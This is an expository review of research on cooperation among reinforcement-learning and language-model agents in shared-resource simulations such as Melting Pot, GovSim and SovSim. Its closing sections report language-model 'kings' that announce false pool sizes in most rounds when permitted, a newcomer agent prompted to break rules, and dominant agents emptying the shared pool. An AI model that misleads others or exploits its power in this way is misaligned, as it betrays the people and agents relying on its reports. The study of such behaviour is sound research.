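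At each step, an unripe berry's chance of ripening is 0.000005 times the number of berries of its colour. With 348 unripe berries of a single colour, about 0.61 ripen per step, compared with about 0.20 in an even mix of three colours. For agents that prefer red, the berries that ripen are worth 1.21 points per step if all are red, 0.61 if all are green, and 0.27 in an even mix. Four red-preferring agents placed with twelve that plant green therefore do better to accept green than to keep the map mixed.

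Another scenario places four red-preferring agents among twelve that plant red. The focal agents are equally outnumbered in both scenarios, so comparing their returns would show how much they lose when the majority has different interests. Researchers could also use roles to test unequal strength, since a role can determine which actions an agent can take.

### Prosocial agents in the commons

In the 2021 version of the open commons, sixteen agents harvest apples that regrow as slowly as in *SocialJax*. Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning methods: the well-established A3C, the newer V-MPO, and OPRE, which is designed for games with several agents. With each method, they trained a selfish group, whose members were rewarded for their own apples, and a prosocial group, whose members shared all rewards.

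The table shows the average number of apples per focal agent, first among the agents' training partners and then in two scenarios with unfamiliar partners.

| Method | Training reward | Training partners | Scenario 0 | Scenario 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | Selfish | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| A3C | Prosocial | 51.2 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| OPRE | Selfish | 16.2 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| OPRE | Prosocial | 64.0 | 23.7 | 10.4 |
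| V-MPO | Selfish | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| V-MPO | Prosocial | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |

The selfish agents collected about 16 apples each, regardless of their partners. Even when they played with each other, they collected only slightly more than half as many as agents that moved at random (30.0), so their scores had little room to fall when they played with strangers.

The prosocial agents started with higher returns, but these fell by 63 to 68 percent in scenario 0 and by 80 to 89 percent in scenario 1, where they earned less than the selfish agents. Each row comes from a single training run, but the pattern is the same for all three methods.

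The returns may well have fallen because the strangers ate apples that the prosocial agents had left to regrow. But the returns cannot confirm this, because they would also have fallen if the prosocial agents had begun to overharvest.

Restraint may not be enough in the open commons of *Melting Pot 2.0*, because the focal agents also have to guard the patches against two strangers that overharvest. In one scenario, the strangers tag others and are good at dodging. In the other, they never tag, because training penalised them for firing. Prosocial agents that train only with each other probably have little reason to learn to guard a patch, since tagging a partner that doesn't overharvest leaves the group with one fewer harvester.

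Still, prosocial training had some benefit among strangers. When *Melting Pot 2.0* repeated the comparison with three training runs per method, prosocial agents had the best average scores in the open commons. They also did best in Clean Up, where no selfish method learned a policy significantly better than acting at random.

### Partners that do not cooperate

Across all games, prosocial agents scored lower on average than selfish ones. Leibo and colleagues found that some prosocial agents did as well as selfish agents in training but scored much closer to random with unfamiliar partners. The researchers attribute this to the agents having learned only to cooperate during training, which left them open to exploitation by defectors.

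In one of their examples, a Stag Hunt, eight agents collect tokens for stag or hare and then meet in pairs. The tokens an agent carries determine what it plays. Two stag hunters earn 4 each, but a stag hunter that meets a hare hunter earns nothing. A hare hunter earns 2 whatever its partner does.

An agent with three stag tokens and one hare token plays a mix of three-quarters stag and one-quarter hare. It earns 3.5 against a pure stag hunter (¾ × 4 + ¼ × 2) but only 0.5 against a pure hare hunter. To protect itself, it would have to notice that its partner is collecting hare tokens and collect them too. An agent that has met only stag hunters has had no reason to learn this.

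The stag hunter loses because the two agents fail to coordinate. "Exploitation" is not quite the right word for this, because the hare hunter earns the same 2 points whatever its partner hunts. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the defector's extra reward depends on the other agent's cooperation.

Results for this game also differ between the two versions of Melting Pot. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, prosocial agents did best in the Stag Hunt and in a similar Prisoner's Dilemma. The scenarios and parts of the training had changed, so it is unclear which change made the difference. A reward-rescaling component added to the training probably moved A3C from last to first among the three methods. Overall rankings are therefore weak evidence of which method produces reliable cooperation.

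In the *Melting Pot 2.0* game Coins, taking a coin of the partner's colour costs the partner 2 points. Focal agents earn most by cooperating with partners that retaliate and defecting against partners that always cooperate or always defect. One retaliating partner lets the focal agent take two coins of the wrong colour within 150 steps, but after a third it takes coins of any colour for the next 150 steps.

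None of the methods learned to cooperate in Coins, but all of them got high scores, because the random agent did so badly. In a hypothetical case where the random agent earns −90, the best agent earns 10, and two defectors earn 0 each, the defectors would score 0.9.

The background agents' returns show more clearly how prosocial agents behaved among strangers. Leibo and colleagues measured these returns in scenarios where the focal agents were not in the majority. On average, background agents earned more with prosocial focal agents than with selfish ones. This suggests that many prosocial agents kept helping others, even where their own scores were low. The main exceptions were cooking and chemistry games that the prosocial agents had never learned to play properly.

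### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition to train agents that cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The four games were Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, a Prisoner's Dilemma with tokens, and Territory: Rooms, in which agents claim parts of the map and can permanently remove each other. Of the 23 teams that reached the final evaluation on 51 scenarios, eight beat the best earlier method.

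The winner did not use learning at all. Its developers wrote a separate set of rules for each game, which the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes:

- In Clean Up, the focal agents line up along a wall. After 35 steps, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others in the line only harvest. A cleaner may also leave to eat when it has seen enough other agents in the water.
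- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they prefer the red tokens, which stand for defection.
- In Territory: Rooms, they turn and fire a claiming beam at the start. They treat any neighbour that does not do the same as an outsider, and attack outsiders they can reach.

These rules helped the focal agents cooperate with each other, often in ways that harmed the background agents. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams whose focal agents earned high returns often left the background agents with low returns, especially if the teams used handwritten rules. In one video from the contest, two focal agents remove the only background agent and then share the territory.

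The winner's success is also limited evidence of generalisation. The top two teams did very well in some games and badly in others, and the winner had the lowest estimated ability in the Prisoner's Dilemma among eight entries Trivedi and colleagues analysed. For ten days before the final, teams could also adjust their agents after seeing their scores on 12 of the 51 final scenarios. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the remaining scenarios were too similar to the public ones.

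In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the entries to find out whether the best scores came from social abilities. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these labels and modelled an entry's expected score as a product of seven factors, one for each ability. If the scenario requires the ability, the factor is the estimated probability that the entry has it. Otherwise, the factor is the entry's base chance, which is the same for every ability the scenario doesn't require.

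For example, an entry with a base chance of 0.95 has an expected score of 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, in a scenario that requires none of the seven abilities. If the scenario requires one ability, and the entry has a 0.5 probability of having it, the expected score falls to about 0.37.

The highest-scoring entries had higher base chances of success, so they did particularly well where none of these abilities was needed. Some lower-scoring entries were estimated to be better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

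The model estimates abilities from scores instead of observing behaviour, so an entry that tricks reciprocating partners into doing the work could appear to be good at reciprocity. Some labels, such as partner choice and ostracism, also always occurred together, so the analysis could not estimate those abilities separately.

The organisers ran a successor contest in 2024 with language-model agents. It also tested cooperation with unfamiliar partners, but in a text-based simulation (*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, 2025).

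### What a low score can mean

A low score may have nothing to do with cooperation. In Allelopathic Harvest, one contest team wanted its agents to turn blue so that they could recognise each other, but it mixed up the codes for red and blue and did poorly.

Even when the agents work as intended, very different behaviour can lead to the same return. Suppose seven trained agents collect 100 apples each in Clean Up. Three strangers then replace three of them, and the remaining four collect only 55 each. The invented figures below show three ways this could happen:

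| What the four focal agents do | Their total cleaning time | Apples per focal agent | Apples per stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cleaning while the strangers eat | Unchanged | 55 | 160 |
| Clean less | Lower | 55 | 55 |
| Clean at the wrong times | Unchanged | 55 | 55 |

The strangers' total reward shows when they are free-riding on the focal agents' work. The time the focal agents spend cleaning then shows whether they have stopped contributing or are only coordinating badly.

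In *Melting Pot 2.0*, some background agents alternate between cleaning for 200 steps and eating for 200 steps. Focal agents should clean while the others eat. If they clean and eat at the same time as the others, nobody cleans for 200 steps at a time, even though every agent does its share.

It makes sense for the focal agents to clean less when others are already keeping the river clean. But it is a poor response to three free riders, because apples stop growing once the river is too dirty. If the focal agents do clean less, researchers could test whether this was sensible by having some agents clean at their old rate and checking whether they earn more.

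Researchers could also give the focal agents new partners that clean whenever others do. Agents that stopped cleaning only to protect themselves should start again. If they don't, their policy may not work outside the group it was trained in.

In the commons, useful measures include how often focal agents take the last apple in a patch and whom they tag. Researchers also need to record what an agent did just before others tagged it, because agents that tag mostly strangers may not be responding to harm. In Territory: Rooms, the contest winner's agents attacked strangers whether or not the strangers had done any harm.

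## Can language-model agents of equal power sustain a commons?

Unlike the learners in Melting Pot, language-model agents can talk to the strangers they meet, and they read the rules of the game before their first move. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues give five such agents the same role and the same right to harvest, which provides a baseline for experiments that give one agent more power, such as Borah's. Most models from 2024 destroyed the resource within two months, while several newer ones preserve it. The older models probably failed mainly because they did not work out how much they could safely take, though some evidence suggests they were also unwilling to limit their harvest.

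### A month in the simulation

GovSim has three versions. In the fishery, agents catch fish from a lake. In the pasture, they are shepherds, and each flock they send out eats one hectare of grass. In the pollution game, they own factories on a river, and each pallet of widgets they make pollutes 1 percent of the water. All three use the same arithmetic, in which the resource starts at its maximum of 100 units and collapses permanently if it falls below 5.

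Each month has four steps:

1. Every agent privately chooses how much to take. If the agents ask for more than there is, the simulation hands out units at random until none are left.
2. A moderator announces how much each agent took.
3. The agents discuss the result, and each one notes what it needs to remember.
4. The remaining resource doubles, up to 100 units.

If the stock is h and the group takes x, the stock does not shrink as long as 2(h − x) ≥ h. The largest sustainable catch is therefore half the stock, or 10 tons per agent when the lake is full. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, 40 tons remain and the next month starts with 80, which lowers the limit to 8 tons each. If the agents take 12 tons each again, the third month starts with 40 tons, too little for another catch of 60.

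An agent has an incentive to overfish because the other agents bear most of the loss. Each ton it catches beyond the limit leaves two fewer tons next month. If the five agents would have shared those two tons equally, the overfishing agent gains one ton now and loses only 0.4 tons later.

### Which models preserved the resource?

Piatti and colleagues ran each game five times with each model. Only five models preserved the resource for twelve months in any run:

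| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

The story used to present the problem made a large difference. GPT-4-turbo preserved the fishery in all five runs but never preserved the pasture. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents have to think only about fish, whereas the pasture involves both sheep and grass. Claude 3 Opus does not fit this explanation, since it did at least as well in the pasture as in the fishery.

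Agents can also preserve a commons but underuse it. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo agents both preserved the lake every time, but GPT-4o agents caught only 59 percent of the fish it could have yielded, compared with 91 percent for GPT-4-turbo agents.

These models are now more than two years old, and later tests have given different results. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, ran the fishery three times with each model. DeepSeek-V3 preserved the lake in every run and caught 99.5 percent of the maximum, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini emptied it in the first month. But Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that a small DeepSeek-R1 variant, with 14 billion parameters, could sustain the resource. Training for step-by-step reasoning seems to help, since van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate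 or Collapse*, report that models with such training did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

Even more recent models sometimes fail in a harder version of the fishery. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in five runs each. Each agent needs 7 units per round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings cannot cover this. A full lake can sustainably provide 50 units per round, and the five agents need 35. All five agents lasted to the end in 21 of the 40 runs. In eight more, the group reached the last round but at least one agent had starved. These figures are not directly comparable with GovSim's survival rates, because agents here can fail by catching too little as well as too much.

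When Rehm let the agents write and vote on binding laws, such as catch limits, the group reached the last round without anyone starving in 30 of the 40 runs. Some of these groups may have had fewer than five members by then, because a law could remove an agent. The increase from 21 runs to 30 suggests that binding rules help, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In another version, the lake shrank during the run until the total supply only just matched the agents' needs, and only 5 percent of groups without laws stayed intact. The agents may still have shown restraint, because they also had to save enough early on to survive the later shortage.

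### What discussion adds

To measure how much talking helped, Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion phase for the four models with the highest survival rates. They report that agents without this phase overused the resource by about 22 percent.

In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort the agents' remarks by type. On average, 54 percent were negotiation, 45 percent shared information or proposed solutions, and only 1 percent belonged to a group that included excuses and punishment, so the agents reached agreements with very little reproach or threat. The labels are approximate, since a human checker agreed with 72 percent of the more detailed ones.

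Discussion in GovSim also begins with a report of everyone's catch, so removing the discussion may remove that information as well as the talk. *Theory of Scene* (2026) separates the two by using a version in which agents cannot talk but still see what the others harvested in earlier rounds.

Many models emptied the lake in the first harvest, which takes place before anyone has spoken, so even a productive discussion would have come too late.

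### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

Universalisation means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. That amount was one agent's share of the sustainable harvest, or 10 tons when the lake was full.

With this hint, groups survived four months longer on average. Claude 3 Haiku had always emptied the lake in the first month, but with the hint it preserved the lake in all five runs. Curvo and colleagues found the same change with GPT-4o-mini in three runs. Llama 3 70B preserved the lake and the river in every run with the hint, but still destroyed the pasture in the first month each time.

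The hint combines a moral question with the result of a calculation. Silverio and colleagues examined both parts and found that most of the improvement came from the number. Prompts with explicit numbers also worked better than abstract ethical advice. The number may matter less for newer models. Van Erven and colleagues found that older models benefited greatly from an explicit limit, while newer ones coped better with implicit limits.

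### Miscalculation or unwillingness?

A group can lose its resource because its members do not know the sustainable catch, or because they know it and take more anyway. The effect of telling agents the limit supports the first explanation, because an agent that simply wanted more fish would have little reason to stop at 10 tons. The agents may also have copied the number because it was in the prompt. Giving them a false limit, such as 15 tons, and checking whether they questioned it would help rule this out.

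The early collapses also look more like mistakes than broken promises, since the agents had not yet agreed on anything. Five agents that empty the lake in the first month get about 20 tons each, but could have caught 120 each over the year. Even a selfish agent that had worked this out would have reason to preserve the lake, unless it expected the others to empty it.

Piatti and colleagues tested the models' abilities separately from the game, with 150 problems for each of four skills. They then compared each model's accuracy with how long its groups survived:

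| Skill | Share of variation in survival time explained |
|---|---|
| Understanding the rules of the simulation | 69% |
| Calculating the limit when told that all agents harvest equally | 76% |
| Calculating the limit without being told what others will do | 82% |
| Choosing a sustainable amount when deciding alone | 92% |

The last skill predicted survival best, but a model can fail that test either by miscalculating the limit or by ignoring it, so the result does not show which explanation is right. The two calculation tests are better evidence for miscalculation, but they are not conclusive, because models that calculate well also tend to be better at other things, such as negotiating.

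When deciding alone, each model chose a sustainable amount in at most about 30 percent of the problems. Yet two of the models preserved the lake in every run, so their groups probably corrected individual choices through discussion.

Groups that combine different models show such corrections as they happen, but researchers often avoid mixing models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, uses one model per group because differences in ability might lead to leadership, deference or exploitation. Curvo and colleagues instead mixed DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o-mini to see whether the stronger model could influence the weaker one.

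| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Runs that lasted twelve months | Average survival in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 of 3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 of 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 of 3 | 1.3 |

In the first two kinds of group, the GPT-4o-mini agents overfished in the first month and cut back after the discussion. When the group had more of them, the first harvest did too much damage. For example, if each GPT-4o-mini agent takes 20 tons and each DeepSeek agent takes 10, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons in a group with one GPT-4o-mini agent, but only 40 in a group with three.

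One published conversation contains signs of both explanations. A GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught 20 tons agreed to take 10 after a DeepSeek agent warned that the lake might not recover. But it also wrote that it had hoped to get ahead, and it promised to hold back only if the others did.

A further experiment suggests that arithmetic is not the whole explanation. Curvo and colleagues designed a game with the same mathematical structure, in which housemates have to remove rubbish before the house becomes unliveable. Eight of eleven models succeeded in every run, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues connect this difference to loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. The difference may also arise because some models tend to choose large amounts, which empties a lake but keeps a house clean. Their success in the rubbish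 game would then not show that they had worked out the limit.

Researchers could separate the explanations more directly by asking each agent for the sustainable catch just before it harvests. If an agent gives the right number but takes more, it is unwilling to hold back or doesn't trust the others to do so. An agent that gives the wrong number and keeps to it has miscalculated.

### When agents have to discover the rules

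In GovSim, the agents can calculate the limit because the prompt describes how the resource regrows. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) withheld this information in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Their agents receive no payoff table or reward formula and have to infer the consequences of fishing from what happens. They chose this design partly because models may have already learned in training how to cooperate in standard games.

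In each round, an agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, from 0 to 1. Its catch is proportional to its effort and to the stock of fish. It eats a fixed amount, stores the rest, and starves if its store falls below zero. It can see what a few others did and how well they fared, and can punish one of them at some loss to itself. The agents then propose rules in ordinary language and vote for one, which everyone sees in the next round.

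Gupta and colleagues compared a harsh environment with a rich one. If R tons remain after fishing in a lake that can hold K, the stock grows by

r × R × (1 − R/K).

Growth peaks at rK/4, when the lake is half full. A lake that holds 100 tons could therefore provide at most 5 tons per round in the harsh environment (r = 0.2) and 15 in the rich one (r = 0.6). The agents started with altruistic instructions, selfish instructions or a mixture, and each condition had ten runs of up to 50 rounds.

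In the harsh environment, groups with the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer when they started out altruistic. Groups with the smaller models collapsed early whatever their instructions. Individual models were hard to rank because the only statistically clear difference was between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

In the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1's groups lasted significantly longer than those of every other model and often reached the 50-round limit. DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its proposed fishing effort early and raised it cautiously after round 40. GPT-4o hardly changed its proposals, and its groups lasted about 30 rounds, as did Claude Sonnet 4's. The smaller models often did better with selfish instructions, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved.

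Gupta and colleagues count a run as collapsed as soon as one agent starves, even if the lake is full of fish, so a short run is not always a failure of cooperation. The two environments also had separate groups, so comparing them cannot show whether agents abandon restraint when fish become scarce.

### Voting, imitation and punishment

Gupta and colleagues then removed some of the ways agents could influence each other. Groups that could neither learn from others' success nor vote on a rule lasted about 16 rounds, compared with an average of 21. Learning from others helped little without a vote (about 18 rounds), possibly because agents copied those whose overfishing was succeeding for the moment.

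Voting without such learning worked best for groups that started out selfish, which lasted 38 rounds on average. Voting alone did not help every model equally, as GPT-4o groups lasted about 17 rounds and the other models' groups about 32. A shared rule may help little if the agents do not improve it.

The evidence on punishment is weaker. In one test, Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off partway through a run, at round 15, and cooperation then declined faster than in groups that kept punishment. But the agents in that test followed fixed formulas instead of using a language model. The tests with language models removed learning from others and voting, but not punishment, so they do not show how much punishment contributed.

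### A greedy newcomer

In their newcomer test, Piatti and colleagues changed the group during a run by adding a fifth agent to four GPT-4o agents after three months. The newcomer used the same model, but they prompted it to make money, to break rules if necessary, and not to care whether any fish were left. It had no information about the group's history.

Across the three games, groups survived in five of 15 runs with the newcomer (33.3 percent) and eight of 15 ordinary runs (53.3 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. All five surviving groups with a newcomer were in the fishery, where GPT-4o had also preserved the lake every time without one. None survived in the pasture, and the overall rate implies that none survived in the pollution game either.

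The timing of the collapses in the pasture is stronger evidence that the newcomer did harm. The five groups there lasted 4.4 months on average, with a standard deviation of 0.49, which means that three lasted four months and two lasted five. Every group survived the three months before the newcomer arrived, then collapsed in the first or second month with the newcomer present.

The greedy newcomer also increased the group from four agents to five. Four agents can take 12.5 units each from a full resource, but five can take only 10, so the original members would have had to cut back even if the newcomer had been considerate. The original members' prompts also differed from the ordinary ones because they included an instruction to care about their village and its people. Runs with a cooperative newcomer and the same prompts would have shown how much harm the greed itself caused.

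The reported harvests do not help settle this. Destroying a full pasture takes more than 95 units, or 19 per agent, but the reported average is 11.5, so that average must leave out part of the harvest. In the fishery, the results used in the published comparison match GPT-4-turbo's ordinary runs rather than GPT-4o's.

It is also unclear whether the original members stopped cooperating. If four of them take 10 units each from a full pasture, 60 remain. A newcomer that takes more than 55 of these destroys the pasture at once, though nobody else has taken too much. The survival rate would be the same if the original members had overgrazed too. To tell the difference, researchers would need to compare the original members' harvests before and after the newcomer arrived.

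In one fishery run, a newcomer instructed to break rules took a large catch in its first month, then reduced it over the following months. The other four agents could not remove it or limit its catch, but they persuaded it in discussion to follow the group's norm.

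## What happens when one language-model agent has more power than the rest?

Borah's simulation, SovSim, gives one agent more power through the rules, whereas the greedy newcomer in GovSim had the same right to fish as the other agents. Groups of equals nearly always kept their resource going for twelve rounds, but most groups with a "king", who may take whatever the others leave, lost it within four. A few kings held back, but the two that Borah shows in detail stopped in the last round, when restraint no longer benefited them.

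### The rules of SovSim

Four copies of the same model share a pool worth $120. In each of up to twelve rounds, every agent takes a multiple of $3, and whatever remains then doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool is permanently lost. The group can therefore take $60 per round from a full pool, or $15 each, without shrinking it. The agents cannot talk to each other.

An agent's income in a round is

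amount it takes / 3 + amount left in the pool / 4.

Taking one more dollar earns an agent about 33 cents but lowers its share of the remainder by 25 cents, a net gain of about 8 cents. Each of the other three agents loses 25 cents. The group would earn the most, $120 per round, if nobody took anything.

Borah compared four games:

- **Equals:** four "citizens" choose at the same time and take at most $30 each.
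- **Boss:** three "workers" choose first. The boss sees what they took, then takes at most $30.
- **King:** the order of moves is the same, with three "peasants" who may each take at most $30 and a king who has no limit.
- **Misreporting king:** before the peasants choose, the king sees the true size of the pool and announces a figure, which may be false. The peasants see only the announcement.

These equal citizens have less incentive to overharvest than the agents in GovSim, where nobody earns anything from a fish until somebody catches it. The $30 limit also prevents any one citizen from emptying the pool. These differences may explain why GPT-4o-mini preserved the pool in every run among equals, even though it emptied GovSim's lake in the first month.

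### Why restraint pays until the last round

Suppose each of three peasants takes $15 from a full pool, leaving $75 for the king to choose from.

| King takes | Left in the pool | King's income | Each peasant's income | Pool next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $75 | $18.75 | $23.75 | $120 |
| $15 | $60 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $120 |
| $66 | $9 | $24.25 | $7.25 | $0 |
| $75 | $0 | $25.00 | $5.00 | $0 |

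A king that takes everything earns $5 more this round than one that takes $15, but it gives up all its future income. Even in round 11, a selfish king earns more by waiting. If it takes $15 in round 11 and everything in round 12, it earns $20 + $25 = $45, compared with $25 if it empties the pool in round 11. In round 12 it has no future income to lose, so it earns the most by taking all $75.

The peasants have a harder choice because they move first. A peasant that takes $15 earns $20 if the king holds back, but only $5 if the king takes the rest. Taking $30 guarantees it at least $10.

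### How many groups survived?

Borah ran each game five times with each of eleven models. The table shows how many of the five runs reached round 12.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | Misreporting king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
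| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Survival rates were on average 34.5 percent lower in groups with a boss, 72.7 percent lower with a king and 87.3 percent lower with a misreporting king than in groups of equals using the same model. The last figure is an average across models, although Borah describes it as a drop of "up to" 87.3 percent. With eight of the eleven models, no group with a misreporting king survived. Borah's conference abstract on the same work gives 86.7 percent, the average for six of these models.

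Borah ran each game only five times, and the runs were not very independent. The models were set to always pick the most probable next word, so repeated runs often came out almost the same. For example, all five Llama-3.3-70B groups with a king ended in round 2 with a total income of about $62. When Borah allowed more variation in the answers, GPT-4o groups with a king survived in four or five of the five runs, depending on the setting, and GPT-4o-mini groups still never survived.

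The average effect of unequal power is better supported than the ranking of the models. Across 120 runs with six models, groups lasted on average 3.2 fewer rounds with a boss than without one, and 6.9 fewer with a king. The difference in survival time between groups of equals and groups with a king was statistically clear for GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, but not for o3 or o4-mini. GPT-4o showed no difference.

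### What a limit on the boss changes

The boss differs from the king only in having a $30 limit. Borah compared the two in six models, where groups lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king.

The limit on what a boss can take matters partly because it lets the workers protect the pool by themselves. If each worker takes $9, $93 remains. A boss that then takes the full $30 still leaves $63, which is enough for the pool to refill. Peasants can't protect the pool this way, because a king can empty it however little they take.

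All five GPT-5 groups survived in this way to round 12. The boss took about $30 in every round, twice an equal share, while the workers took about $9 each. If they took exactly these amounts for eleven rounds and everyone took $30 in the last, the boss would earn about $293 over the game and each worker about $216. The group's total would be $942, the average that Borah reports. In a group of equals that takes $15 each for eleven rounds and $30 each in the last, everyone earns $230.

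The workers lost little by yielding to the boss, because the money they left in the pool also earned them income. Still, the boss took more than half of what the group extracted in a normal round, which isn't obvious from the survival rate of 100 percent or the equality score of 0.94.

Borah's efficiency measure can also be misleading. It compares the amount a group takes with the most it could sustainably take, but a group earns more by taking less than that maximum. GPT-4o groups with a boss scored 0.74 on efficiency and earned $1,083, while GPT-5 groups scored a perfect 1 and earned $942.

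### Does the king always destroy the pool?

Borah concludes that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the resource. The main evidence is that, across the eleven models, survival time tended to be shorter when the dominant agent took a larger share of the remaining pool (a correlation of −0.86).

The rules produce part of this correlation. If the peasants leave $75, a king that takes $66 or more ends the game immediately, so groups whose kings take very large shares cannot last long. The correlation confirms that heavy taking destroys the pool, but it doesn't show why some kings take so much.

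The average share also doesn't show how a collapse happened. In the Llama-3.3-70B groups, the peasants took $15 each in round 1 and the king took $60, leaving $15, which doubled to $30. In round 2, the peasants took $9 each. Only $3 remained, and the pool collapsed although the king took nothing that round. The king's share was 80 percent in the first round and zero in the second, an average of 40 percent. GPT-5's boss had a similar average, 37 percent, but its groups always reached round 12.

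Llama's peasants apparently aimed to take moderate amounts but failed to adjust to a smaller pool. When the pool held $30, the whole group could sustainably take only $15, but three peasants took $9 each, for a total of $27.

In other groups, the peasants took a lot because they expected the king to take a lot. One o3 peasant argued that it should take $30 because the king would almost certainly take whatever the peasants left, so its own income depended only on what it took. Peasants played by GPT-5 and o4-mini argued similarly. This motive is called fear in the two-player games.

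The peasants' fear can also bring about the outcome they fear. In the first round, o4-mini peasants took $27 each on average, leaving about $39. The king then took about $29, leaving too little for the pool to recover. This king took less than twice an equal share of the full pool's sustainable yield, which careful peasants could have offset by taking less. If all three peasants take $30, the pool shrinks to $60 even if the king takes nothing.

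In the Gemini-3.1-Flash groups, the peasants took more than an equal share in every round, but the king did so in only one round out of twelve, and the pool survived. A powerful agent can therefore make up for overharvesting by the others, just as the GPT-5 workers made up for their boss.

### Could the kings work out the consequences?

In GovSim, models that chose sustainable amounts when deciding alone also tended to preserve the resource as a group. Borah gave six models similar tests, each with 50 questions, and found that groups still did worse under a king even when their models had done well on the tests.

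Every GPT-4o-mini group with a king collapsed in the first round, even though the model chose a sustainable amount in every test question. All the models computed regrowth almost perfectly, and in 92 to 96 percent of questions they identified that steady restraint earns more over several rounds than taking the maximum at once.

When the peasants left $78, one GPT-4o-mini king calculated that it would earn $26 by taking all of it, $25.75 by taking $75 and $25.50 by taking $72. It chose $72 and described the remaining $6 as a reasonable amount for regrowth. Its arithmetic for the current round was correct, but it did not calculate what it would lose in later rounds.

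The king may also not have been told that $6 was too little. The prompts Borah published include the rule that the remainder doubles, but not the rule that the pool disappears below $12. In the game with a misreporting king, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both wrote that a remainder of $3 would grow to $6. The regrowth test included the $12 rule, so a model could answer the test correctly without being given the rule in the game.

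Because the prompt left out the threshold, some collapses look more deliberate than they were. But the kings still took too much, since leaving $6 would have cut the next round's pool from $120 to $12 even without the threshold. Repeating the game with the threshold in the prompt would show how many kings stop just above it.

When agents had equal power, models that chose sustainable amounts more often in the test tended to last longer. This is weak evidence that the skill mattered, because the pattern depends on o4-mini, which had the lowest test score and the only failures. The other five models survived every run.

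The word "king" is another possible cause, since language models are trained on many stories about greedy kings. To test this, Borah replaced the role names with neutral ones such as "Agent A" and "Agent D" and kept the rules the same. GPT-4o-mini groups still collapsed in all five runs, with the dominant agent taking 98 percent of the remaining pool. GPT-4o groups still survived in all five, with the dominant agent taking 30 percent, almost the same as before. The labels therefore made little difference for these two models. However, GPT-4o-mini nearly always takes too much and GPT-4o nearly always holds back, so a model whose behaviour depends more on the situation, such as GPT-5, would be a more sensitive test.

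### Kings that misreport the pool

In the fourth game, kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, or 93.9 percent. GPT-4o and o3 supplied 83 of these rounds because their groups survived longer.

| Model | Rounds | False announcements | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40 | 100% | $17.10 |
| GPT-5 | 14 | 100% | $30.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 100% | $26.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6 | 100% | $18.30 |
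| o3 | 43 | 91% | $44.30 |
| o4-mini | 6 | 50% | $120.00 |

The average error covers only the rounds with a false announcement. Five of the models announced too little, which could persuade peasants to take less and leave more for the king. GPT-4o-mini announced too much.

The prompt encouraged these announcements by telling the king that the figure did not need to match the true value and asking it to explain its "strategy for this announcement". The result shows that most models mislead when given permission, but it does not show that they would do so without it.

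The announcements also did not necessarily mislead the peasants, whose instructions gave the pool's value as $120 and warned that the announced figure might be false. In one run, the GPT-4o-mini king announced $150 in the first round, and a peasant noted that this was above the maximum. One o3 peasant correctly identified the starting pool as $120 although the king had announced $80.

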